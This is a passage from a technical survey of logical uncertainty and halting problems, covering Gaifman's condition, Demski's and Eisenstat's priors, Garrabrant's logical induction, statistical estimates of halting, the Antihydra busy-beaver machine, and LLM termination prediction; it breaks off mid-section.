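If φ(n) is "Z is still running after n steps", every credence on the right is 1. The credence that Z never halts must then also be 1, so the credence that h = 1 is 0. By the same argument, every true Π1 statement gets credence 1.

For arithmetic, the condition gives every true statement credence 1 and every false statement credence 0. PA settles every statement that a finite calculation can check, so those statements already have these credences. If every φ(n) does too, the condition ensures that "for all n, φ(n)" also has credence 1 if true and 0 if false. Repeating the argument for longer and longer statements extends the result to all of arithmetic.

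The condition doesn't determine the credence in CH if we impose it only on statements about all natural numbers. Forcing can change c without changing the natural numbers, so if ZFC has a model with the standard natural numbers, it has such models with c = 0 and with c = 1. We can divide the probability between them as we like.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, study the condition for languages that can also describe unknown facts about the world. They ask when a growing number of positive instances makes a generalisation nearly certain. Let G be "this experiment always succeeds". Since G implies that the first n trials succeed,

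P(G given n successes) = P(G) / P(first n trials succeed).

Suppose P(G) is 0.2. If the denominator falls towards 0.2 as n grows, as Gaifman's condition requires, the credence in G approaches 1. If it falls only to 0.5, the credence in G never rises above 0.4. The initial credence in G must also be above 0, because evidence cannot raise a credence of 0.

Hutter and colleagues prove that suitable credences exist. They use models in which any two different functions that the language can name differ on some input that it can name. They list all the statements that are true in some such model, choose for each statement one of these models in which it is true, and give the ith model probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The resulting credences satisfy Gaifman's condition and are positive for every statement on the list.

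But under Gaifman's condition, some consistent statements must get credence 0. "Z halts" is one such statement if the language can name only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Demski's procedure violates the condition because it gives every consistent statement a positive credence, since it could draw that statement first. Demski acknowledges that under this procedure the credence in a generalisation need not approach 1 as the number of known instances grows.

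### The price of believing true Π1 statements

Gaifman's condition requires certainty about all true arithmetic statements, which no program can achieve, even in the limit. We might settle for a program that keeps revising its credences P₁, P₂, P₃, … so that its credence in every true Π1 statement approaches 1. Its credence that Z never halts would then approach 1.

A Π2 ("pi-two") statement is a claim that a search succeeds for every number, such as "This program halts on every input." Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a result about these statements in July 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they found that if credences in true Π1 statements converge to 1 and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, some short true Π2 statements get arbitrarily low credences in the limit.

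To see why, let D be the statement "infinitely many of the credences Pₙ(D) are below 1%", which refers to its own credences. D is a Π2 statement because it means that for every N, a search beyond N finds a credence below 1%.

1. Suppose that D is false. Then there is some N after which every Pₙ(D) is at least 1%.
2. "After N, every Pₙ(D) is at least 1%" is then a true Π1 statement, so the program's credence in it approaches 1.
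3. That statement implies that D is false. If the program's credences respect this implication in the limit, its credence in D approaches 0, which contradicts step 1.

So D is true, yet the program's credence in D falls below 1% infinitely often. If the credence converges, its limit is at most 1%. We can replace 1% with a much smaller number, such as 1 divided by a googol, and D need not be long as long as that number has a short description.

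One way to avoid this result is to give up convergence to 1 for some true Π1 statements. Demski's procedure does this by always leaving some credence for "Z halts".

### Moving credences by choosing which theorems to reveal

A program cannot recognise every consequence of PA, but its credences can obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", since truth tables are enough to check these. It could start with such credences and update them by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a person who chooses which theorems to reveal can push the program's credences almost anywhere without lying. The simplest proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

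Let x be a statement with credence strictly between 0 and 1, and assume that no theorem of PA has credence 0. Then some theorem t has credence at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have credence above 1/2 and every statement that PA refutes would have credence below 1/2, and a program like q above would lead to a contradiction.

Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". Suppose that x has credence 1/2 and that t has credence 1/2 given x. Revealing "x implies t" has this effect:

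| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x and t are both true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x is true and t is false | 1/4 | 0 |
| x is false | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The odds of x fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Each further theorem of this kind at least halves the odds again, so ten of them reduce the credence in x from 1/2 to less than 1/1000. Theorems of the form "not x implies t" raise the credence again. If PA never settles x, someone could alternate between the two kinds of theorem to make the credence swing between values near 0 and near 1 forever. If PA does prove x, the reasoner may be confident that x is false until it sees the proof.

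Real mathematicians update in a similar way. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem proved using the axiom of choice, which says that we can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may make someone less confident in the axiom. Demski also worries that a reasoner might mislead itself by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

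### Eisenstat's prior

One response, raised in a discussion of Demski's result, is that the reasoner ignores how its evidence was selected. Someone shown only red balls from a pit of coloured balls should conclude less about the pit if the person choosing the balls prefers red. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found credences that treat each revealed theorem as the output of a random process.

Eisenstat draws statements at random, as Demski does, but discards one only if truth tables show that it contradicts the statements kept so far, which a program can check. The nth statement kept represents the nth statement that someone proves or observes. When the reasoner learns a theorem, it updates on both the theorem and the fact that this theorem came next in the sequence.

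Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of producing x. Until the revealed statements settle x by truth tables, the next statement could be x, so the credence in x is at least 1%. Likewise, the credence in x is at most 1 minus the chance of drawing "not x".

The order of the theorems also makes no difference. Earlier statements affect later draws only by ruling some out, and the same set of statements rules out the same draws in any order. The credences converge, and their limit is coherent with PA if the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA.

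The limits on manipulation are weak for long statements, which the procedure rarely draws. If each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing x, the lower limit on the credence in x is one in a billion. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the idea by drawing programs that print lists of statements instead of drawing single statements.

### Calculations that would finish

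A coherent reasoner cannot be uncertain about the googolth digit of π, because PA proves which digit it is. For the same reason, it must be certain of the output of every program that halts, however long the program runs. Yuan explains that the remaining uncertainty is about which model of PA is the true natural numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherent credences as what a reasoner could achieve after thinking forever.

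Programs that approximate coherent credences can assign the digit's possible values credences between 0 and 1 before calculating it, but convergence alone does not make these estimates reasonable. A program could give the correct digit a credence of 0.001 until it finished the calculation, then switch to 1, and its credences would still converge to a coherent limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, inductive coherence, which concerns whole sequences of statements. A sequence is quickly computable if some program prints its nth statement within a time that is polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. Let Mₙ(φ) be the nth estimate of the credence in φ. The estimates are inductively coherent with T if they meet three conditions for all quickly computable sequences:

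1. Mₙ(false) approaches 0, where "false" is a fixed contradiction.
2. If T proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If T proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

For example, suppose a program can quickly print a sequence of theorems φₙ whose shortest proofs grow much faster than n. If ψₙ and χₙ are both the statement "false", exactly one statement of each triple is true. By conditions 1 and 3, Mₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even though the nth estimate may come long before anyone could find a proof of φₙ.

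A modified version of Demski's procedure meets these conditions. It draws random programs, treats what each one prints as a list of statements, and keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far. A computable version runs the programs and looks for contradictions for a time that grows with n. As the number of draws increases, the procedure becomes almost certain to draw a program that prints all the φₙ. That program's list contains only theorems, so it conflicts with the other lists only if they are inconsistent with T. The procedure can therefore accept infinitely many theorems at once when they follow a pattern, whereas Demski's original has to draw each one separately.

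Inductive coherence still does not lead to the natural credence of 1/10 for each possible value of a distant digit of π. PA proves that each of the digits at positions 10, 100, 1000 and so on has exactly one of ten values, so the ten credences for a digit must add up to nearly 1 far along the sequence. But Garrabrant and colleagues could not rule out that the credences consistently favour 7, even if only a tenth of these digits are 7s.

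## Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a condition stronger than inductive coherence, which can rule out a bias towards 7s among the distant digits of π. It treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.3 that Z halts is an offer to buy or sell shares in "Z halts" at 30 cents each. Roughly, the prices are reasonable if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited gains from them while risking only a limited amount.

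### The criterion

The definition has three ingredients:

- A deductive process is a program that lists more and more theorems. For example, by day n it could have listed every statement with a ZFC proof of at most n symbols.
- A market is a program that sets a price Pₙ(φ) from 0 to 1 for every statement φ on every day n. Traders can buy or sell shares at that price.
- A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day n, which determines how many shares to buy or sell given the prices so far. The program must finish in a time polynomial in n, and the number of shares must depend continuously on the prices.

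ZFC neither proves nor disproves some statements, so shares in them never pay out. The definition values these shares using plausible worlds. A world labels every statement true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels obey the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and it labels every theorem listed so far true.

A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

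Suppose a market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process lists this theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. From that day on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also gain from statements that ZFC never settles. If "Z halts" costs 30 cents and its negation costs 60, one share of each costs 90 cents. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth $1. A trader can gain 10 cents a day by buying the pair, without knowing anything about Z.

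*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why plausible worlds matter. If shares had value only when someone proved the statement, their prices would measure provability instead of truth. Shares in both "Z halts" and its negation would be worthless, because ZFC proves neither.

The criterion relaxes a requirement that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to argue for the laws of probability. They argued that a rational person's credences should not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair to the person but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the person does not can make a Dutch book, so only someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would be safe. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to polynomial-time traders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017)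 notes that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial. Allowing only faster traders would give a weaker criterion.

### How to find the prices

The market has to choose prices that traders can't exploit, but what the traders do depends on the prices. If strategies could be discontinuous, there might be no suitable price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and consider a trader that buys a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This trader gains at any price. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the trader buys a share worth $1 for less than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader sells a worthless share for at least 50 cents.

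Now suppose the trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 50 cents or more, and moves gradually from buying to selling in between. At 49.5 cents it neither buys nor sells, so the market can safely set that price. The sentence χ is then true, but the trader has no shares in it.

Other traders may react more sharply and push the price closer to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if χₙ is the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents", then the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably profit by guessing which side it is on.

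For a strategy that trades in many statements at once, the market can find prices as follows:

1. Take any list of prices. Raise each price by the number of shares that the trader would buy, or lower it by the number that the trader would sell, without going below 0 or above 1.
2. The strategy is continuous, so this adjustment is too. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged.
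3. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing. It can't gain from either in any world.
4. The exact prices may be irrational, but a program can search for rational ones that are close enough to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2^−n dollars. Its gains over all days then add up to at most $1.

The algorithm protects the market from every trader by combining them all into one "trading firm". It lists all polynomial-time traders and makes versions of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each version scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than its budget. The firm multiplies the trades of the kth trader's version with budget $b by 2^−(k+b), which limits the firm's total loss to $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. But the market sets its prices so that the firm gains at most $1, so no trader can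 exploit it.

### Statements that ZFC will settle

As with inductive coherence, if a program can quickly print the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long their proofs are. This result is called provability induction. If the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until the process proved the statement, and repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never hold more than one unsettled share. By a similar argument, the prices of refutable statements approach 0.

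For example, suppose that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and that ZFC can prove this for each input separately, by tracing the program's run, but can't prove the general statement. For large n, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input takes far longer. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly $1.

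Suppose that a tenth of the statements "the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7" are true, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common. The price of the nth statement on day n then approaches 10 cents, which matches the natural credence of 10%. If the price were often 8 cents, a trader could buy shares at that price and make an average profit of 2 cents a share, because a tenth of them would pay $1.

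The googolth digit is the 100th in this sequence. The theorem describes only what happens as n grows, so it does not guarantee that the digit's price is near 10 cents on day 100. Once the process has proved what the digit is, the price approaches $0 or $1.

### Statements that ZFC leaves open

The price of every statement converges, even if ZFC never settles it. If a price kept moving between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining more than 20 cents each time. Demski showed that someone who chooses the order of theorems can make some Bayesian reasoners' credences swing forever. Convergence prevents this for a logical inductor, provided a program can generate the order.

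The limiting prices P∞ are also coherent. If a theorem had a limiting price below $1, a trader could wait for its proof and then buy an underpriced share every day. Traders could use similar strategies to exploit violations of the other laws of probability. P∞ is therefore a probability distribution over the completions of ZFC, like the one from Demski's procedure.

Coherence alone allows any credence from 0 to 1 that Z halts. Logical induction excludes both extremes. If the price of "Z halts" approached 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on.

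| Price falls below | Total spent, at most | Shares held | Net worth if Z halts, at least | Loss if Z never halts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $0.50 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 25 cents | $0.75 | 2 | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| 12.5 cents | $0.875 | 3 | $2.125 | $0.875 |
| 6.25 cents | $0.9375 | 4 | $3.0625 | $0.9375 |

The trader never spends more than $1, but the number of shares grows without limit. ZFC does not refute "Z halts", so on every day there is a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the limiting price of "Z halts" must be above $0. A similar strategy that sells shares shows that the price is below $1.

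This trader would not make any money in reality, because Z never halts and so all the trader's shares are worthless. The trader counts as exploiting the market only because ZFC never rules out the worlds in which Z halts.

The same result, called non-dogmatism, applies to every independent statement, including CH, so the limiting credence that c = 1 is also strictly between 0 and 1. This holds whether or not CH has a definite truth value, because the market depends only on what ZFC proves.

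Garrabrant and colleagues also give limits that depend on how complex a statement is. Let κ(φ) be roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. There is a positive constant C such that, for every independent φ,

C × 2^−κ(φ) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ).

These limits, called Occam bounds, allow more extreme credences for more complex statements. They are very weak in practice. If the shortest program that prints "Z halts" has 1,000 bits, the lower limit is C/2^1000, and the theorem gives no value for C.

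Adding an axiom can change the credences. If ψ is consistent with ZFC, we can divide the credence in "φ and ψ" by the credence in ψ to get a credence in φ given ψ, capped at 1. These conditional credences form a logical inductor for ZFC plus ψ. For example, the credence that Z halts approaches 0 given that there is an inaccessible cardinal, because ZFC with this axiom proves that Z never halts.

### Halting at all and halting within a time limit

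Three theorems describe a logical inductor's credences about halting. Each concerns a sequence of programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. These programs can be very slow to run, but another program must be able to print their instructions quickly.

| What the programs do | What happens to the credences |
|---|---|
| Every pₙ halts | Pₙ("pₙ halts") approaches 1 |
| ZFC proves of every pₙ that it never halts | Pₙ("pₙ halts") approaches 0 |
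| No pₙ halts, whether or not ZFC proves it | Pₙ("pₙ halts within f(n) steps") approaches 0, for any computable function f |

A rule that gave credence 1 to every claim that a program halts would satisfy the first theorem but not the second. Together, the first two theorems mean that a logical inductor learns to separate halting programs from provably non-halting ones whenever an efficient pattern distinguishes them.

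We can apply the third theorem to Z by letting every pₙ be Z and choosing f(n) to be 10↑↑n, a tower of n tens. The credence on day n that Z halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, because running Z for f(n) steps would give a proof in ZFC that it doesn't halt by then. But the credence that Z halts at all approaches a positive number.

As with Demski's credences, the probability of halting that remains in the limit belongs to completions in which Z halts after a nonstandard number of steps. A logical inductor would eventually put a price of almost nothing on a contract that pays $1 if Z halts within a googol steps. It would keep a positive price on a contract with no bound on the number of steps, even though neither contract ever pays.

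There is no similar distinction for CH, because no sequence of finite calculations tests it.

Credences about consistency follow the same pattern. The credence that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1, while the credence that ZFC is consistent stays below 1. The first credence approaches 1 even if the logical inductor is given only theorems of PA. If a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also comes to assign low credence to their consistency, often long before the process reaches the contradictions. Assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would easily give the earlier results, but not this one.

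### Expected values, and why z does not have one

Garrabrant and colleagues extend the approach from statements to numbers. Their definition of a logically uncertain variable requires a description that the theory proves is true of exactly one number. They focus on variables between 0 and 1, and define the expected value of X on day n as the average price of the statements

"X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n".

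The number h qualifies, because ZFC proves that exactly one number is 1 if Z halts and 0 if it does not. On day 4, the statements are "h > 0", "h > 1/4", "h > 1/2" and "h > 3/4", and each is true exactly when Z halts. If all four have a price of 0.3, the expected value of h is 0.3. In general, the expected value of h approaches the limiting credence that Z halts, and the expected value of c approaches the limiting credence in CH.

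The term z does not qualify. ZFC proves that at most one number fits its description, "the number that Z outputs", but proving that some number does would require proving that Z halts.

Without this requirement, the expected value of z would approach 1, however unlikely Z is to halt. In the definition, "X > r" means "every number that fits the description of X is greater than r". If Z never halts, no number fits the description of z, so every statement of this form about z is automatically true. If Z halts, z is 1, and all the statements in the average are true as well.

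Suppose the credence that Z halts is 0.3. On the same reading, the expected value of 1 − z would be 0.7, since the statements "1 − z > r" are true only if Z never halts. The expected values of z and 1 − z should add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.7. We could instead read "X > r" as "some number fits the description of X and is greater than r". The expected value would then be 0.3 for z and 0 for 1 − z, which add up to 0.3.

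One remedy is to give z the default value 0 when Z never halts, which turns z into h. Another is to condition on Z halting. In ZFC with the axiom "Z halts", z is a proper variable with an expected value of 1, but this doesn't help us decide how likely Z is to halt.

Chaitin's Ω qualifies, because ZFC proves that it is a unique number between 0 and 1, but its limiting expected value is too high. Every completion of ZFC implies that the programs that really halt do halt, and some imply that others halt too. In each completion where Z halts, the value of Ω is at least 2^−|Z| above its true value, where |Z| is the length of Z in bits. The limiting expected value therefore exceeds Ω by at least 2^−|Z| times the limiting credence that Z halts. The expected value of h is too high for the same reason.

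BB(215) also has a unique value, but ZFC proves no upper bound for it, so a theory of bounded variables does not cover it. If the definition of expected value were extended to cover it, the result would be infinite. The limiting credences give positive weight to completions in which BB(215) is nonstandard, so the credence that BB(215) exceeds k never falls below some fixed positive amount, however large k is.

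### How much the criterion tells us

The theorems describe what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of the statement. The other looks for a margin ε for which the price is 1 − ε or less on some day after the one the program calculated. If the statement is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always give the right answer, which is impossible because no program can decide, for every statement, whether ZFC proves it.

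The criterion also doesn't restrict the prices on any finite set of days. We could change every price on day 23 to 0, or change the prices on the first trillion days, and a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite gain in finitely many days. The criterion therefore can't show that today's credence in "Z halts" is unreasonable. The algorithm that sets prices against the trading firm produces particular credences, but they depend on arbitrary choices such as the order in which it lists the traders.

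For h and c, waiting longer helps only a little. Non-dogmatism excludes limiting credences of 0 and 1, and coherence connects the credences to those in other statements, but neither result determines whether 1% or 99% is more reasonable. Results about accuracy don't help either. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor keeps giving about 80% credence to statements in a quickly computable sequence, and the proportion of these that are true converges, then the limit is about 80%. But this applies only to statements that the theory settles, so no track record can show whether a credence in CH is accurate.

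The trader who buys "Z halts" only ever loses money, but its hypothetical gains should still affect the price because a list of ZFC's theorems contains no evidence against nonstandard numbers. Keeping the credence positive also lets us later add any consistent axiom, including "Z halts", and still have a logical inductor.

Another, more general reason to accept this limitation is that no computable process can have coherent limiting credences and also become certain of every true Π1 statement. If the theory were ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, the credence that Z halts would approach 0, but the same problem would arise for a different machine, and the theory would still not decide CH.

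The algorithm is also extremely slow, and we can't make it focus on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of predicting sequences. No program can carry out that method, but it resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They write that it is an empirical question whether a similar approach with a limited set of fast traders would work well in practice.

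*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) still presents logical induction as one way to assign credences before a proof is available. Its example is a program that must predict whether another program will cooperate with it. A search for proofs up to a certain length either finds one or does not, whereas a logical inductor gives a degree of confidence that can change while the search continues.

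## Estimating whether a running program will halt

Logical induction allows almost any credence between 0 and 1 that Z halts. Another way to reach a credence is to treat a program as a random draw from a large collection and ask how often such programs halt. We can then ask how likely a random program is to halt later if it has run for t steps without halting.

### The conditional halting probability

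Generate the program by tossing a coin for each digit, as in the definition of Ω. Let Ωₜ be the probability that it halts within t steps. It then halts later with probability Ω − Ωₜ, and never halts with probability 1 − Ω. If the program is still running after t steps, only the last two possibilities remain, and they add up to 1 − Ωₜ. Therefore

P(halts eventually, given no halt within t steps) = (Ω − Ωₜ) / (1 − Ωₜ).

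Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, give the example of a simple machine with eight three-digit programs. Two halt at step 1, one halts at each of steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt.

| Steps so far | Ωₜ | Still running | Of these, will halt | Chance of halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/8 | 6 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 3/8 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
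| 14 | 4/8 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 15 | 5/8 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 16 | 6/8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

We can calculate Ωₜ for any t. If the machine reads at most one digit per step, it reads at most t digits in t steps, so we only need to try finitely many strings. But the formula also contains Ω, which no program can compute. No program can calculate the conditional probability p to arbitrary accuracy, even for a single t, because we could then find Ω from Ω = Ωₜ + p(1 − Ωₜ).

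Running the programs for longer gives a lower bound on p. In the example, someone who has watched all eight programs for 8 steps knows that, of the six that were still running after step 1, at least one halts, so the chance was at least 1/6. The true value was 2/3, but they can't learn this from the first 8 steps.

As t grows, the conditional probability approaches 0, because Ωₜ approaches Ω while 1 − Ωₜ never falls below 1 − Ω. D'Abramo uses a Bayesian argument in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines* to reach a similar conclusion, that for any chosen level, the chance of halting is below it after some running time. No program can calculate that time for every level. If a program could find, for every k, a t that made the probability less than 2^−k, then Ω − Ωₜ would also be less than 2^−k, and we could compute Ω as accurately as we liked, which is impossible.

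For small programs, people can sometimes determine whether each one halts. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, solved the halting problem for all programs of up to 84 bits on one machine, and found the first 64 bits of its Ω. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, explain that proving the value of BB(5) meant deciding whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines halts. The paper describes programs that each detect one kind of endless behaviour and return "unknown" when they don't find it.

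### Why late halting times are rare

Calude and Stay's main argument is that halting times have short descriptions. If an N-bit program halts at step t, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a description of about N bits, and most large numbers have no description that short. For example, programs of fewer than 90 bits can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 100-bit strings. Calude and Stay prove that an N-bit program still running after 2^(2N+2d+1) steps, where d is a constant that depends on the machine, can halt only at one of these unusual, compressible times.

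A simpler count also shows that halting times are rare. There are 2^N programs of N bits and each halts at most once, so at most one in 1,024 of the first 2^(N+10) steps is the halting time of any of them.

However, this doesn't make halting itself unlikely, because a program could halt at any of infinitely many later steps. The six-state machine that holds the busy beaver record does halt, but only after more steps than we could simulate one by one.

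To obtain a probability, Calude and Stay further assume a computable distribution over times. They draw a time from it at random, as well as drawing a random program. For any k, we can then calculate a time T such that the chance of drawing a time beyond T is less than 2^−k. The chance that the program is still running at T and then halts by the drawn time is therefore also less than 2^−k.

This bound depends on the distribution of drawn times and gives little information about the programs. In the example above, suppose we draw time i with probability 2^−i and let T be 10. Three of the five surviving programs halt, but we see one halt only if the drawn time is at least 14, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192.

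Calude and Stay defend the assumption by arguing that any computable distribution makes very long times rare, so the choice of distribution matters little in the limit. They suggest that if a program that searches for counterexamples to a conjecture runs past the threshold without halting, that would be good evidence for the conjecture. But their program for Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, so it would have to run for more than 2^6,969 steps, and they call such computations hopeless.

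### Cut-offs estimated from samples

An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever we stop it, and its answers improve the longer it runs. To estimate whether a program will halt, such an algorithm runs the program up to a cut-off time and, if the program is still running, guesses that it never halts. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, derive a cut-off from the fact that late halting times are compressible and show that this cut-off cannot be significantly improved.

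Calude and Dumitrescu (2020), in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, estimate the cut-off from data instead. They record the running times of many independently sampled programs that halt, and use them to approximate the unknown distribution. They choose a cut-off that keeps the probability of error within an accepted level.

Suppose that 99% of halting programs finish within 10,000 steps. With this cut-off, we wrongly give up on 1% of the programs that halt. But this is not the chance that a program still running after 10,000 steps will halt, which also depends on how many programs run forever:

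| In 1,000 programs | Halt after the cut-off | Never halt | Chance that a survivor halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 halt | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 990 halt | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

We cannot determine which row applies from the running times of halting programs. The sample must also represent slow programs fairly. If we collected it by running random programs for a day, it would contain no program that takes a year to halt.

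### A case where almost every machine is easy

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe a program that correctly decides halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a first cell and extends forever to the right. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

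The proof considers a random machine with n states, where n is very large:

1. In its first k steps, the machine almost always enters a new state each time, because there are so many to choose from.
2. The rule for a new state is equally likely to move the head left or right, so the head follows a random walk.
3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off the end with probability 1. About half of the machines fall off at the first step and another eighth at the third.
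4. For a large enough k, and an n much larger still, nearly all machines therefore fall off within k steps.

The deciding program runs each machine until it halts, falls off the end of its tape or repeats a state, which takes at most about n steps for a machine with n states. It gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off, but not if a state repeats. As n grows, the proportion of machines without an answer approaches 0.

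Almost none of the machines that it decides do anything interesting. If falling off the edge of the tape counted as halting, almost all machines would halt instead of almost none. The proof also fails if the tape is endless in both directions, as in the busy beaver problem, because the head then has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the theorem holds there. They prove a weaker result for every kind of tape. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and each rule avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the proportion of machines with no rule for halting is (n/(n + 1))^(2n). These machines never halt, and their proportion approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

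They compare the theorem to a count of C++ programs that includes those with syntax errors. Almost every program would then fail to compile, so almost every question about what programs do would have an easy answer.

### Antihydra

Statistics can be more informative when they describe one particular program. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* describes a six-state machine whose behaviour reduces to simple arithmetic. Start with x = 8 and a balance of 0. In each round, add 2 to the balance if x is even or subtract 1 if x is odd, then multiply x by 1.5 and round down. Antihydra halts if and only if the balance reaches −1, which happens once x has been odd more than twice as often as even.

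If even and odd values were as unpredictable as coin tosses, the balance would follow a random walk that goes up 2 or down 1 with equal probability. It would rise by 1/2 per round on average. Let r be the chance that it ever falls to one below its current value. It can do this immediately, with probability 1/2. Otherwise it first rises by 2 and must then fall by one level three times, so

r = 1/2 + r³/2.

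The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Since the walk tends to rise, r is the smaller one. From a balance of b, the walk must fall b + 1 levels to reach −1, so the chance of ever halting is r^(b+1).

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Balance | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Estimated chance of halting | 62% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 0.8% |

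BusyBeaverWiki reports a simulation of 2^38 rounds (about 275 billion), after which the balance was above 2^37. The estimated chance of halting is therefore below about 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) uses the same kind of model and gives a bound of 10^−200,000,000, which corresponds to a balance of about a billion.

The simulation supports the model, which predicts a balance of about 2^37 after 2^38 rounds. But Antihydra is deterministic, and nobody has proved that its even and odd values keep behaving like coin tosses, a question related to Kurt Mahler's long-standing open problem about multiples of powers of 3/2. A reasonable credence should therefore allow for the model being wrong. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an undiscovered pattern eventually makes Antihydra halt should put the probability of halting at about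 one in a million, however small the model's estimate is.

Antihydra was still unsolved in November 2026, although researchers were settling other six-state machines quickly. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number of undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September 2026, partly because of AI solvers. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used a system based on Google's Gemini to find and formally prove arithmetic rules like Antihydra's for eleven other machines. These rules turn each halting question into a question about arithmetic without answering it. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative that such machines are near the limits of what ZFC can prove. If ZFC could neither prove nor disprove that Antihydra halts, Antihydra would never halt.

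### How well language models predict termination

Language models can also read a program's code and estimate whether it halts. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested five models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition. The models had to predict whether each program terminates on all inputs. Always predicting termination would be right for about 66% of the programs.

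When a model predicted that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless run as a graph, called a witness, which another program checked. The table gives F1 scores, which are close to 1 only if a model finds most programs of a given type and rarely mislabels others as that type.

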